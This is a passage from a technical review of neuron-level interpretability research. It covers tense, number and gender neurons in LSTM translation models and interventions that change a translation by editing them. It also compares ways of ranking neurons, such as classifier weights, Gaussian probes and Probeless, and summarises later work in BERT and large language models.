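The most detailed case is the tense neuron in an English-Arabic model. The preprint gives its F1 as 0.56, while the published version gives 0.66. The neuron tends to be positive on present-tense verbs, such as "recognizes" and "recalls", and negative on past-tense ones, such as "disbursed". Changing its value can change the tense of the translation.

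The neuron is mistakenly positive on "Spreads" where that word is a noun, and weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments". Bau and colleagues attribute the mistakes on the last two words to confusion with the "-s" of the third person singular.

The neuron is also negative on "held", which has no "-ed" ending, and they take this as a sign that the neuron uses context as well as spelling. But "held" is always a past form, and the encoder reads all its letters, so it could have learned this one word without using context. A better test would use verbs such as "set" and "put", which can have the same form in the present and the past.

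"Tense" may not be quite the right name either. Bau and colleagues list "commemorate" as a present-tense example and "published" and "held" as past-tense ones, but in the test sentences "to commemorate" is an infinitive and the other two are participles ("has published videos" and "meeting, held on 11 May"). The neuron may therefore separate past forms of verbs, including participles, from all other forms. Dalvi and colleagues' verb neuron 1902 is similar. It is strongly positive on "Supports" and strongly negative on "misappropriated", which is also a participle in their example.

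The table gives the tense neuron's best match in each of the other 17 models. The numbers are absolute correlations from the published version. Each neuron's F1 for tense and its rank as a tense detector within its own model are in brackets.

| Target language | Closest model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.69 (0.60, 1st) | 0.58 (0.61, 2nd) | 0.48 (0.46, 1st) |
| Arabic | 0.66 (0.62, 1st) | 0.57 (0.43, 3rd) | |
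| Spanish | 0.56 (0.59, 1st) | 0.36 (0.46, 3rd) | 0.22 (0.26, 8th) |
| Chinese | 0.51 (0.54, 1st) | 0.30 (0.28, 6th) | 0.18 (0.29, 2nd) |
| Russian | 0.50 (0.52, 1st) | 0.39 (0.54, 1st) | 0.29 (0.08, 27th) |
| English (auto-encoder) | 0.33 (0.51, 1st) | 0.19 (0, 319th) | 0.03 (0, 471st) |

The matches are meaningful because the researchers found them by correlation alone, yet the matched neurons also detect tense. Of the 14 matches in other translation models, 13 are among the ten best tense detectors in their own model, and seven rank first.

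Translation seems to produce a tense-detecting neuron more reliably than copying does, but a model can evidently learn one from copying too. In one of the three auto-encoders, which only learn to copy, the matching neuron is that model's best tense detector, with an F1 of 0.51, about as good as the ones in the Russian models. Copying also requires telling "supported" from "supports". The matches in the other two auto-encoders don't detect tense at all. Bau and colleagues conclude that tense emerges in a real translation model but not in an auto-encoder, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

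They also suggest that the Chinese models have weaker matches because Chinese verbs don't mark tense. The three Chinese correlations average 0.33, compared with 0.38 for Spanish and 0.39 for Russian, but the best Chinese match is slightly stronger than the best Russian one. With only three models per language, this difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between the translation models as a whole and the auto-encoders is larger.

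The information that separately trained models share therefore depends partly on their task. Position is useful to all of them, tense is useful mostly to models that translate, and noun gender is useful only to models that translate into a language with grammatical gender.

### Focused and distributed tags

Dalvi and colleagues used their linguistic classifiers to compare how many neurons different properties need. For each tag, they counted how many top neurons it takes to reach 25% of the weight mass (the sum of the tag's absolute weights). If all roughly 2,000 neurons had equal weights, the count would be about 500.

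Every kind of tag described needed far fewer neurons than that, but the number varied a lot. The names of months needed only a couple. Full stops at the end of a sentence, question adverbs such as "where", and German postpositions each needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, and locations were also spread across many neurons. In general, closed classes, which have a small and fixed set of words, were concentrated in fewer neurons than open classes, which constantly gain new words. This makes sense because the twelve months occur in similar contexts, while nouns have little in common beyond their grammar.

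Part of the difference may come from the classifier. If it averages its error over all words, as NeuroX's code does, a rare tag contributes little to the error, but its weights incur the same penalty as any others. The classifier then uses fewer neurons for a rare tag, which makes the tag look more focused. This can't fully explain the difference, because full stops are very common and still need few neurons. The L1 penalty may also hide neurons that duplicate others.

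The researchers also compared the top neurons of related tags. Some neurons were important for all kinds of adjectives, and others only for comparatives or superlatives. In French, several neurons for the third person singular and plural of the future tense corresponded to a single neuron for the future tense in general. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the model recognises a hierarchy of linguistic properties. But some overlap is inevitable however the encoder organises its information. Every verb with a detailed future tag also has the general one, so a neuron that helps to predict the general tag will often help to predict the detailed ones too.

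They also trained a classifier to predict whether a word is at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence. The classifier's top neurons were the same position neurons that ranked high in their cross-model comparison, though position is probably the easiest property to detect with either method.

### A neuron that no standard label describes

Among the neurons that rank high by MaxCorr, Bau and colleagues found one that responds strongly to numbers at the beginning of a sentence. The test set includes numbered paragraphs from UN resolutions, so some sentences begin "31 . Recognizes" or "12 . Reiterates". The neuron has a strongly negative activation on these numbers, but not on numbers later in a sentence, such as the "2" in "Thursday, 2 April 2015". It also doesn't respond strongly to other words that open a sentence.

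Standard tag sets have a label for numbers but none for numbers that open a sentence, so a labelled search would have missed this neuron unless someone had already thought of the combination. The neuron is the best example of what a ranking without labels can add. Bau and colleagues support their description with a heat map of ten sentences and give no F1 score. Researchers could now use a simple rule to label every number that opens a sentence, then use the mixture classifier to measure how reliably the neuron detects them.

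## Changing tense, number and gender in the translation

A neuron's activation can correlate closely with verb tense and still have no effect on the translation, because the decoder may get the tense from somewhere else. Bau and colleagues therefore changed the values of neurons that correlated with tense, number or grammatical gender and checked whether the translation changed too. They measured success in an English-Spanish model.

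### The five steps

The protocol uses a development set, which is text kept apart from the training data.

1. The researchers tag the English sentences and their Spanish translations for the property, such as tense, with spaCy.
2. A program called fast_align links each English word to the Spanish word or words that translate it. They trained it on two million sentences of UN text.
3. For each neuron, they fit a Gaussian mixture classifier that predicts the tag of the Spanish word from the neuron's activation on the English word.
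4. For each word with the property they want to change, they set the $k$ most predictive neurons to a chosen value $\alpha$. They do this after the encoder has finished and before the decoder starts.
5. They tag and align the new translation. If the English word now aligns with a Spanish word that has the desired property, they count a success.

The classifiers that identified the tense neuron predicted properties of the English word. The third step instead takes its labels from the translation, because the researchers want to control the translation. Gender labels have to come from the translation, since English nouns like "parties" have no grammatical gender.

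The fourth step changes the neuron's value only at the target word. In "The committee supported the efforts", it changes the vector for "supported". The encoder reads the sentence in order, so the vectors for "the efforts" may still indicate that the event is in the past, and the decoder can use those vectors too.

As described, the protocol also uses the same development set to choose the neurons and measure success, and the reported rates are for the best value of $\alpha$. This makes the rates slightly optimistic, though probably not by much for tense, where the researchers chose one neuron and tested it on thousands of words.

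### The formula for the new value

Bau and colleagues define the new value as

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's mean activation for the property they modify from, $\mu_2$ is its mean for the property they modify to, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the change.

With these definitions, a positive $\beta$ moves the neuron's activation away from the target property's mean. Suppose a neuron averages −0.3 on past-tense verbs and 0.4 on present-tense ones, and we want to change past tense to present. Then $\mu_1 - \mu_2 = -0.7$, and $\beta = 0.5$ gives $\alpha = -0.3 - 0.35 = -0.65$, which is further from the present-tense average than −0.3 is. The table compares this with the same formula when $\mu_1$ is the mean of the target property.

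| $\beta$ | $\alpha$ as defined ($\mu_1$ = past, $\mu_2$ = present) | $\alpha$ with the means swapped |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 0.75 |

The version published at ICLR has the same formula and definitions, so it doesn't settle the matter. Either $\mu_1$ is the mean of the target property, or $\beta$ is negative. These readings are equivalent, because using $-(1+\beta)$ in the formula as defined gives the same $\alpha$ as using $\beta$ with the means swapped. The first reading seems more likely, since $\beta = 0$ then sets the neuron to its mean value for the target property and a positive $\beta$ overshoots it. The mistake is probably only in the wording, because the tense results could hardly have come from moving the neuron away from the target. The sign is still worth checking when reimplementing the method.

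### Success rates

Tense gave the best results. These are the counts when the researchers changed only the most predictive neuron:

| Original tense | Now past | Now present | Both | Neither | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 1,225 | 67% |
| Present | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 3,235 | 49% |

Changing the activation of one neuron out of 500 on a single word switched the translation from past to present tense two-thirds of the time. This is the strongest evidence in either translation paper that a single neuron can affect a particular grammatical choice.

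The two directions differ mainly in how often the word ended up with no tense, which happened to 25% of the past-tense words and 42% of the present-tense ones. The original tense disappeared about equally often, in 92% and 91% of cases. Bau and colleagues call a word without tense a partial success. That is fair if the decoder produced an infinitive, but not if it dropped the verb or produced something unrelated, and the counts don't separate these cases. The counts also omit the unmodified translations, some of which would have had no tensed verb anyway.

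At its highest success rate for tense, the modification lowered BLEU by about 2 points. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the reference translation keeps the original tense. If the reference is "El Comité apoyó los esfuerzos de las autoridades" and the system changes only "apoyó" to "apoya", the sentence's BLEU score falls from 100 to 59, even though the system made the intended change.

Number and gender were harder to change than tense. Bau and colleagues achieved a success rate of at most 37% for number and 21% for gender. Both results came from changing five neurons, and changing more did not help.

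### The example translations

Bau and colleagues also give example translations, which they describe as cherry-picked. In the most detailed one, they change the activation of a number neuron on the word "parties" in "The interested parties". This neuron's activation is negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones.

| Value | Spanish translation | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | "open particular" (plural) |
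| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | "Interested observations" |
| −0.25, −0.125 or 0 | Las partes interesadas | "The interested parties" |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | "The interested party" |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | "Interested question" |
| 0.5 or 1 | Gran útil | "Great useful" (singular) |

At 0.125, the article and the adjective become singular along with the noun, though the researchers changed only the vector for "parties". They attribute this to the decoder, which has learned to produce Spanish phrases whose words agree. The neuron therefore seems to affect the grammatical number of the whole phrase, not just the ending of one word.

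But only one of the listed values gives the intended translation. At 0.25 the noun is a different word, and at 0.5 the phrase is nonsense. The success rate would not measure these errors, because "Gran útil" counts as a success if the aligner links "parties" to either of these singular words.

The example for tense is "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities". Without any change, the Spanish model produces "apoyó", a completed past action. At a value of −3 it produces the imperfect, "apoyaba", which describes an ongoing or habitual past action, and at 0 it produces the present, "apoya".

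The activation values don't follow the transition from past to imperfect to present that Bau and colleagues describe. An LSTM neuron's actual activation on "supported" must be above −1, so −3 lies beyond it rather than between it and zero. If the neuron is negative on past-tense verbs, as its positive correlation with the Arabic tense neuron suggests, the order from low to high is imperfect, completed past, present. The decoder would then produce the imperfect when the neuron is pushed even further from the present than the completed past.

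These examples also show the problem with erasing neurons by setting them to zero. Zeroing the number neuron leaves "Las partes interesadas" unchanged, so an erasure test on this phrase would suggest that the neuron does nothing. Zeroing the tense neuron changes the verb from past to present, so it replaces this verb's tense rather than removing it.

### Values that an LSTM neuron cannot take

The researchers changed the same sentence from past to present in other languages, using a value of 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −1 for Russian. Chinese verbs don't mark tense, and the researchers needed a value of −50. The model then added 正在, which marks an action in progress, so the verb means "is supporting".

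LSTM activations lie strictly between −1 and 1, so values like 10, −20 and −50 are far outside the range, and even the −1 used for Russian is just outside it. While producing another word, the decoder might give "supported" an attention weight of only 0.02, which would reduce an activation of −0.5 to −0.01. A value of −50 would still contribute −1, more than the neuron could normally contribute even with all the attention on "supported". The change therefore affects the whole sentence and not just the verb.

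Tests with such values still show that the decoder's response to this neuron involves tense, and in which direction, because an arbitrary disturbance of this size would be more likely to produce nonsense than a fluent sentence in a different tense. The signs also fit the earlier correlations. The neurons that most closely match the Arabic tense neuron in the French, Russian and Chinese models all correlate negatively with it, and in those languages negative values produced the present tense. If the researchers used these matches, then neurons found by correlation alone also have the same function in different models, which supports the idea behind the cross-model ranking.

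The tests don't show that the neuron determines tense when the model runs normally. Real activations lie between −1 and 1, so they can change by at most 2, while the value of −50 used in the Chinese example is at least 49 away from any of them. If the decoder responds roughly in proportion, the neuron's full natural range would have only about 4% of the effect of that change, and the rest of the information about tense would have to come from other neurons or other words. The French and Arabic examples are hard to judge because Bau and colleagues list one value that worked, not the smallest one. The Spanish examples are better evidence because they use ordinary values, 0 and 0.125.

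### Why gender was harder to change

Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are more distributed than tense, so that changing a few neurons is not enough. The English-Spanish model whose top neurons they catalogued offers some support: neuron 269 follows the gender of a noun's Spanish translation, but two of the top 20 SVCCA directions also appear to detect it. But if gender were just spread over more neurons, changing more than five should have helped. This objection isn't decisive, because setting each neuron separately can produce combinations of values that never occur in the model. Later researchers tried shifting many neurons at once in multilingual BERT.

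A neuron may also predict a property without the model using that neuron. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70m, a small language model, more internal features mark plural nouns than affect the verb's form when altered. Step 3 of the protocol selects neurons by how well they predict the target property, so it could easily pick some that the decoder doesn't use.

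But I think the more important difference is in the grammar of Spanish.

Spanish marks tense and number with endings, so the decoder can change them and keep the same word, but most nouns have only one gender. "Isla" ("island") has no masculine form, so the decoder can only produce a masculine noun by using a synonym or the wrong word. Adjectives and articles have both forms, but they must agree with their noun, and changing the vector for "interested" does not change the gender of "partes". We would therefore expect a low success rate for gender even if one neuron encoded it perfectly. To find out whether the low rate comes from Spanish nouns or from how the encoder represents gender, researchers could measure success only on nouns that have both forms, such as "delegado" and "delegada" for "delegate".

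Errors in tagging and alignment also affect the rates. If the tagger is right 95% of the time and the aligner 90%, and their errors are independent, a perfect intervention would score about 86%. Other errors raise the measured rate. Spanish can express the past with a present-tense auxiliary, as in "ha apoyado" ("has supported"), and if the aligner links "supported" only to "ha", the protocol counts a change to the present that never happened. Errors of this size can't explain a rate of 21%, since the same tools measured 67% for tense. They may affect gender more than tense, though, because some Spanish nouns, such as "representante", look the same in both genders.

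### Grammatical gender and the gender of people

Bau and colleagues wanted to control gender to address bias, as in the Google Translate example of the Turkish doctor and nurse. They suggest that if we know the right gender from metadata or another source, we could push the system toward it, and they call their experiment a modest step in that direction. By the time they published, Google had dealt with this particular example by offering both translations.

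In both of their gender examples, the model swaps one noun for another with a different grammatical gender, and neither example involves the gender of a person. The translation of "The interested parties" changes from "Las partes interesadas" to "Los partidos interados". "Partidos" is masculine, but it usually means political parties, and "interados" is a misspelling. In the translation of "Questions relating to information", "Cuestiones" changes to "Temas", a masculine word for "topics". Correcting the Turkish example would require changing a pronoun in a model that translates into English, which they did not try.

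The gender bias persists in translation models newer than LSTMs. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) tested English-Italian models on pairs of sentences that mention someone's profession and differ only in the pronoun that reveals the person's gender, such as "he" or "she" for a librarian. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got the gender right in both sentences. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) extended the test to language models in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. The table gives the percentages for both studies.

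| Model | Correct for men | Correct for women | Both sentences of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoder-decoder models** | | | |
| OPUS-MT | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 |
| mBART | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
| **Language models** | | | |
| Llama2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 |

None of the three encoder-decoder models produced the feminine "la meccanica" for a mechanic the sentence calls "she". *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) likewise found that OPUS-MT gave only masculine forms of "mechanic" in Russian, even when the context was clearly feminine.

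The largest improvement among the language models came from training TowerBase further on instructions for translation tasks, which produced TowerInstruct. Accuracy for women more than doubled, while accuracy for men fell by 5.5 points. The studies use fast_align and spaCy, as Bau and colleagues did. They count a word as wrong if the tagger finds no gender, so the true accuracies may be somewhat higher. All six models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the newest systems may do much better.

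Manna and colleagues (2025) cite Bau and colleagues' work as the only earlier attempt that they know of to control gender through the internal workings of a translation model. They also present as a finding that gender is widely distributed in the LSTM, which Bau and colleagues had only conjectured.

### Gender neurons in language models

Researchers have since edited neurons connected with the gender of people, mostly in language models that continue or rewrite English text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) studied five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each neuron in their study adds a fixed vector to the model's state, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. One neuron in Llama-7B has a coefficient of 0.38 for "The guard is a", which favors "man", and −0.41 for "The nurse is a", which favors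 "woman". Like the LSTM's gender neuron, it has opposite signs for the two genders, but here the signs follow a stereotype about people.

They also found units that matter to almost everything the model does. Setting the parameters of just two of them to zero cut accuracy on reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5%, and on arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%, so they excluded such units before choosing 50 neurons to edit. Editing those neurons in Llama-7B raised the score on a stereotype test, where 100 is ideal, from 58.5 to 61.6 and left other abilities almost unchanged. Choosing the 50 neurons another way raised the score to 70.4, but arithmetic accuracy fell to 2%. The improvement without side effects is real but small, and the bias score alone would have favored the more damaging method.

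In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for feminine, masculine and gender-neutral neurons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They asked each model to rewrite a sentence in one of the three forms and switched off the neurons for the other two. On their larger dataset, switching off Qwen's masculine and gender-neutral neurons raised the share of feminine words in feminine rewrites by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra word in 600. The largest gain for any form was 0.89 points, in Llama.

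The effects are small partly because the prompt already specifies the right gender. Two annotators judged that the unmodified models used it in 85% and 87% of 200 outputs, and the modified models in 99% and 94%. One annotator also found that the share of outputs preserving the original meaning fell from 93% to 86%, while the other saw no loss. The experiment shows that modifying these neurons can make a requested change more reliable, which is easier than overriding what the model would otherwise write.

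### Changing directions instead of neurons

In the closest successor to the LSTM experiment, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) edited directions in the activations of Llama-3-8B. They found these directions by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. They edited features instead of single neurons because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so changing it has side effects.

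They then had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one feature at a multiple of its highest observed activation. They tested tense, number and gender, with 64 examples in each setting, and used probes to check whether the property had changed. One feature was often enough to change the property, though not for every property, and the other properties usually stayed the same. The same feature can also work in several languages. One was among the most influential features for gender in all 15 of the studied languages that mark gender.

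Unrealistic values remain a problem. Brinkmann and colleagues report that they usually had to set a feature to a value outside its observed range. They found that the right value depended on the property and the language, and that extreme values often made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in their scoring for *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*. They changed tense and aspect (for example, whether an action is completed or ongoing) in Llama and Qwen models by adding a direction for the target property and, in some tests, also subtracting the direction for the original one. They counted an output as a success only if it had the new property, contained a verb and was not highly repetitive, so a phrase like "Gran útil" would be less likely to pass.

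When the model was free to write any sentence, the intervention produced the desired tense in 94% of cases with Llama and 96% with Qwen. The rates were much lower when the prompt contained a sentence that the model had to repeat or convert to another tense. The best result was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect in both models. Translation resembles these harder tasks because the source sentence already fixes the tense and the intervention has to override it.

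## Checking whether a labelled ranking finds neurons the model uses

Changing one neuron changed the tense of many translations, which is good evidence that the decoder responds to that neuron. Linguistic correlation analysis, which ranks neurons by a classifier's weights, has less evidence of this kind because researchers have mostly tested its rankings with more classifiers.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object to this practice on two grounds. A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the neurons it receives, so a good probe can hide a bad ranking. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Belinkov was one of the six researchers behind the LSTM papers, so this is partly self-criticism.

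By then, Durrani and colleagues had applied the method beyond translation, to BERT, XLNet, the recurrent model ELMo and a Transformer version of ELMo. They found that neurons for parts of speech were mostly in the lower layers and neurons for syntax in the higher ones, except in BERT, where both were spread over all the layers. The sets of neurons for different tags overlapped least in XLNet.

To check their rankings, they masked all but 20% of the neurons and measured the classifier's accuracy. With ELMo's top neurons, the classifier got 83.0% of part-of-speech tags right, compared with 30.8% for random neurons. The gap was much smaller for semantic tags, 81.2% compared with 75.8%. Like the 2018 masking test, this one didn't change the model itself, so it can't show whether ELMo uses the neurons.

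### Two other ways to rank neurons

Antverg and Belinkov compared the classifier's ranking with two others. The first comes from Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. They suspected that rankings based on weights are fragile, because the weights depend on the penalties, each neuron's variance and correlations between neurons. They preferred to select neurons by how well the neurons together predict the label.

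The obvious way to do this is to find the best single neuron, then the best one to add to it, and so on. But every candidate set needs its own probe, and choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way would mean training about 38,000 of them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a probe that they train only once. For each value $v$ of an attribute, such as past or present tense, they fit a multivariate normal distribution to the activations. The probability of $v$ given a set of neurons $C$ is then

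$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\, \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}$$

Building the probe for a different set of neurons only requires picking out the matching entries of the means $\mu_v$ and covariances $\Sigma_v$. The probe extends Bau and colleagues' one-neuron mixture classifier to many neurons. Across 36 languages, about 35 neurons were enough on average to capture a reasonable share of the information about an attribute. The probe's weakness is that it assumes activations are normally distributed. If an informative neuron's activations have a different distribution, the probe models them badly and the search may miss the neuron.

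Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking, Probeless, needs no classifier at all. It scores every neuron by the differences between its average activations for the values of the attribute:

$$r = \sum_{z,\,z'} \left| q(z) - q(z') \right|$$

Here $q(z)$ is the average activation vector of all words with the value $z$, and the absolute value applies to each neuron separately. For an attribute with two values, the score is the gap between the two averages. The invented example below shows what the score leaves out.

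| | Average, present | Average, past | Gap | Standard deviation within each tense | Accuracy of the neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 57% |
| Neuron 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Over 99% |

Probeless ranks neuron 1 first because it has the larger gap, although its activations vary so much that it barely predicts tense. The Gaussian search would start with neuron 2. A linear classifier without penalties would also give neuron 2 more weight, over 500 times as much if the two neurons vary independently.

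In these experiments, Antverg and Belinkov rank neurons by the classifier's absolute weights, averaged over the labels. The 2018 ranking instead merged the labels' lists by weight mass, which they found placed unimportant neurons near the top. The change should matter little for attributes with two values, since the weights for the two labels mirror each other.

### Crossing probes with rankings

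If accuracy depends on both the probe and the ranking, we can separate their effects by pairing each probe with rankings it didn't produce. Antverg and Belinkov did this for three layers of multilingual BERT, using nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as number, case and tense. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

In each one, they trained a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on up to 150 of the top neurons from each of seven rankings: the three above, their reverses, and a random order.

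In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its own best ones, at least when the sets were large enough. In other cases, the activations fitted a normal distribution so badly that the linear probe won even with random or reversed neurons. Someone who compared each method only on its own ranking would have attributed the better result to the neurons rather than the probe.

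The rankings were still informative. When Antverg and Belinkov kept the probe fixed, the top neurons generally did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the bottom ones. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but its own ranking worked better for larger sets. The Probeless ranking usually came third in these tests.

Part of the Gaussian probe's accuracy came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured this with the random-tag test that Hewitt and Liang had introduced, which they call a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

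| Probe on ELMo | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. The last row shows that accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gives slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity. Its accuracy may be higher only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

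In multilingual BERT, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one with every ranking, once the neuron sets were large enough. The Gaussian probe also beat the linear one with badly chosen neurons in most of the part-of-speech tests. This is consistent with its lower selectivity, because pronouns, determiners and other function words are few and frequent, so a probe can memorise them.

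### Zeroing and shifting neurons in BERT

To find out which neurons multilingual BERT uses, Antverg and Belinkov gave it whole sentences in English, Spanish or French. They changed the chosen neurons in one layer for every word with the attribute, then looked at which word the remaining layers predicted.

They counted a success only if the new word had the same dictionary form as the original and a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "prepared" doesn't. This is stricter than Bau and colleagues' criterion, which accepts a different noun as long as its gender or number is right.

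Setting neurons to zero achieved very little. Zeroing up to about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually left the output unchanged. When more were zeroed, the model mostly predicted punctuation or common words such as "and". In some tests, zeroing from the bottom of a ranking gave better results than zeroing from the top.

They then shifted the neurons towards the other value instead:

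$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i \left( q_i(z') - q_i(z) \right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ falls from a chosen strength $\beta$ for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49% of the predicted words, and 37% of all predictions were successes. Zeroing the same 50 neurons changed 1% of the words and produced no successes. Shifting neurons at the bottom of the rankings had no effect on the output.

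BERT's 37% success rate is striking because changing more than five neurons had not helped with gender in the LSTM. The rate is higher among nouns that can change gender, since the 37% counts nouns with only one gender as failures. But BERT only had to produce another form of a word it had just read, whereas the LSTM's decoder had to write a whole translation.

The comparison with zeroing is uneven because Antverg and Belinkov chose $\beta = 8$, which moves the top neuron by eight times the gap between the two averages. If a neuron averages 0.2 for feminine words and −0.1 for masculine ones, it moves by 2.4, whereas zeroing it on a typical feminine word moves it by 0.2. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave few successes. As with the extreme values in the LSTM experiments, the result shows that the model responds to these neurons in the expected way, but not that they determine a word's gender when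 the model runs normally.

Independent evidence supports shifting, though. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared methods that remove a property from a model's activations with methods that switch it to another value. Switching tended to change the property more completely and was more reliable overall, even between methods that were otherwise nearly identical.

An intervention also has to affect the model's own output, and recent studies don't always meet this condition. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, selected under 1% of BERT's neurons with an L1 penalty and copied their activations from AI-written texts into human-written ones. This changed the verdict of a separate probe on BERT's activations from human to AI for 1% to 8% of the texts, about 10 to 16 times as often as copying the activations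 of random neurons did. Because the verdict was the probe's and BERT itself wasn't trained to detect AI-written text, the experiment can't show that BERT uses these neurons for anything.

### Which ranking works best for interventions?

Antverg and Belinkov changed increasing numbers of neurons until changing more added few successes. The table shows their success rates at that point, averaged over eight language-attribute pairs in three layers, with the average number of neurons changed in brackets.

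| Model | Linear classifier | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 21% (93) | 16% (91) | 25% (59) |
| XLM-R, another multilingual model | 20% (79) | 9% (90) | 20% (51) |
| Separate English, Spanish and French models | 36% (51) | 32% (53) | 36% (33) |

In multilingual BERT, Probeless has the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 tests, although it usually came last in the probing experiments. The Gaussian ranking, which had given the best small sets of neurons for probing, does worst. Information that is easy to read therefore doesn't always matter most to the output. In the other models, Probeless and the linear classifier have the same average success rate, and Probeless's main advantage is that it needs fewer neurons.

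But I think this test favors Probeless. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the gap between its averages, and for an attribute with two values, Probeless ranks neurons by exactly that gap. No other ranking can move the activations further with the same number of neurons. This could explain why Probeless needs fewer neurons and why it causes more unrelated errors. Antverg and Belinkov found the same kind of problem with using a probe to test its own ranking.

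Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, may have had the same problem with a different intervention. They masked the top neurons for one concept and measured how much this suppressed that concept and others. Masking the top neurons ranked by their largest activations suppressed the target concept more than masking those ranked highest by Probeless or a probe. If masking means setting to zero, this is unsurprising, because zeroing changes neurons with large activations the most.

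All three rankings also damaged other concepts, partly because the same neurons rank highly for several concepts. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%.

A fairer comparison would hold the size of the disturbance constant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for directions instead of neurons, in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested a range of directions

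$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. When $\lambda$ is large, the direction is close to $\Delta\mu$, the same difference of averages that Probeless uses one neuron at a time. When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within a class, as a good classifier would. They compared all the directions at a strength that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

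For true and false answers, the best directions for probing were again not the best for changing the output. A direction close to the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of averages. For positive and negative reviews, the best probe direction worked about as well as the difference of averages. This suggests that larger shifts don't fully explain Probeless's success, and that its advantage depends on the property.

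Researchers can also rank neurons directly by their effect on the output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares the drop in the probability of the correct answer after zeroing a neuron with how much the neuron's activation reveals about the label. The two rankings can differ, since only the zeroing ranking involves the model's output. Zeroing requires a separate run of the model for each neuron.

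### Agreement between methods

Fan and colleagues looked for a way to judge rankings without a probe or an intervention. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide because even random sets of BERT neurons scored 81% to 92%. It was also slightly biased toward rankings that came from a classifier. With 30 neurons, these reached 93% to 95%, while the Probeless ranking reached 92%.

They proposed measuring how well each method agrees with the others. For two lists of top neurons, the overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 50 that share 25 neurons have an overlap of 25/75, or 0.33. A second score, NeuronVote, gives neurons points for their positions on all the lists, builds a consensus list from the points, and measures each method's overlap with it. These are the averages for parts of speech in BERT:

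| Ranking | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Linear classifier, both penalties | 0.258 | 0.514 |
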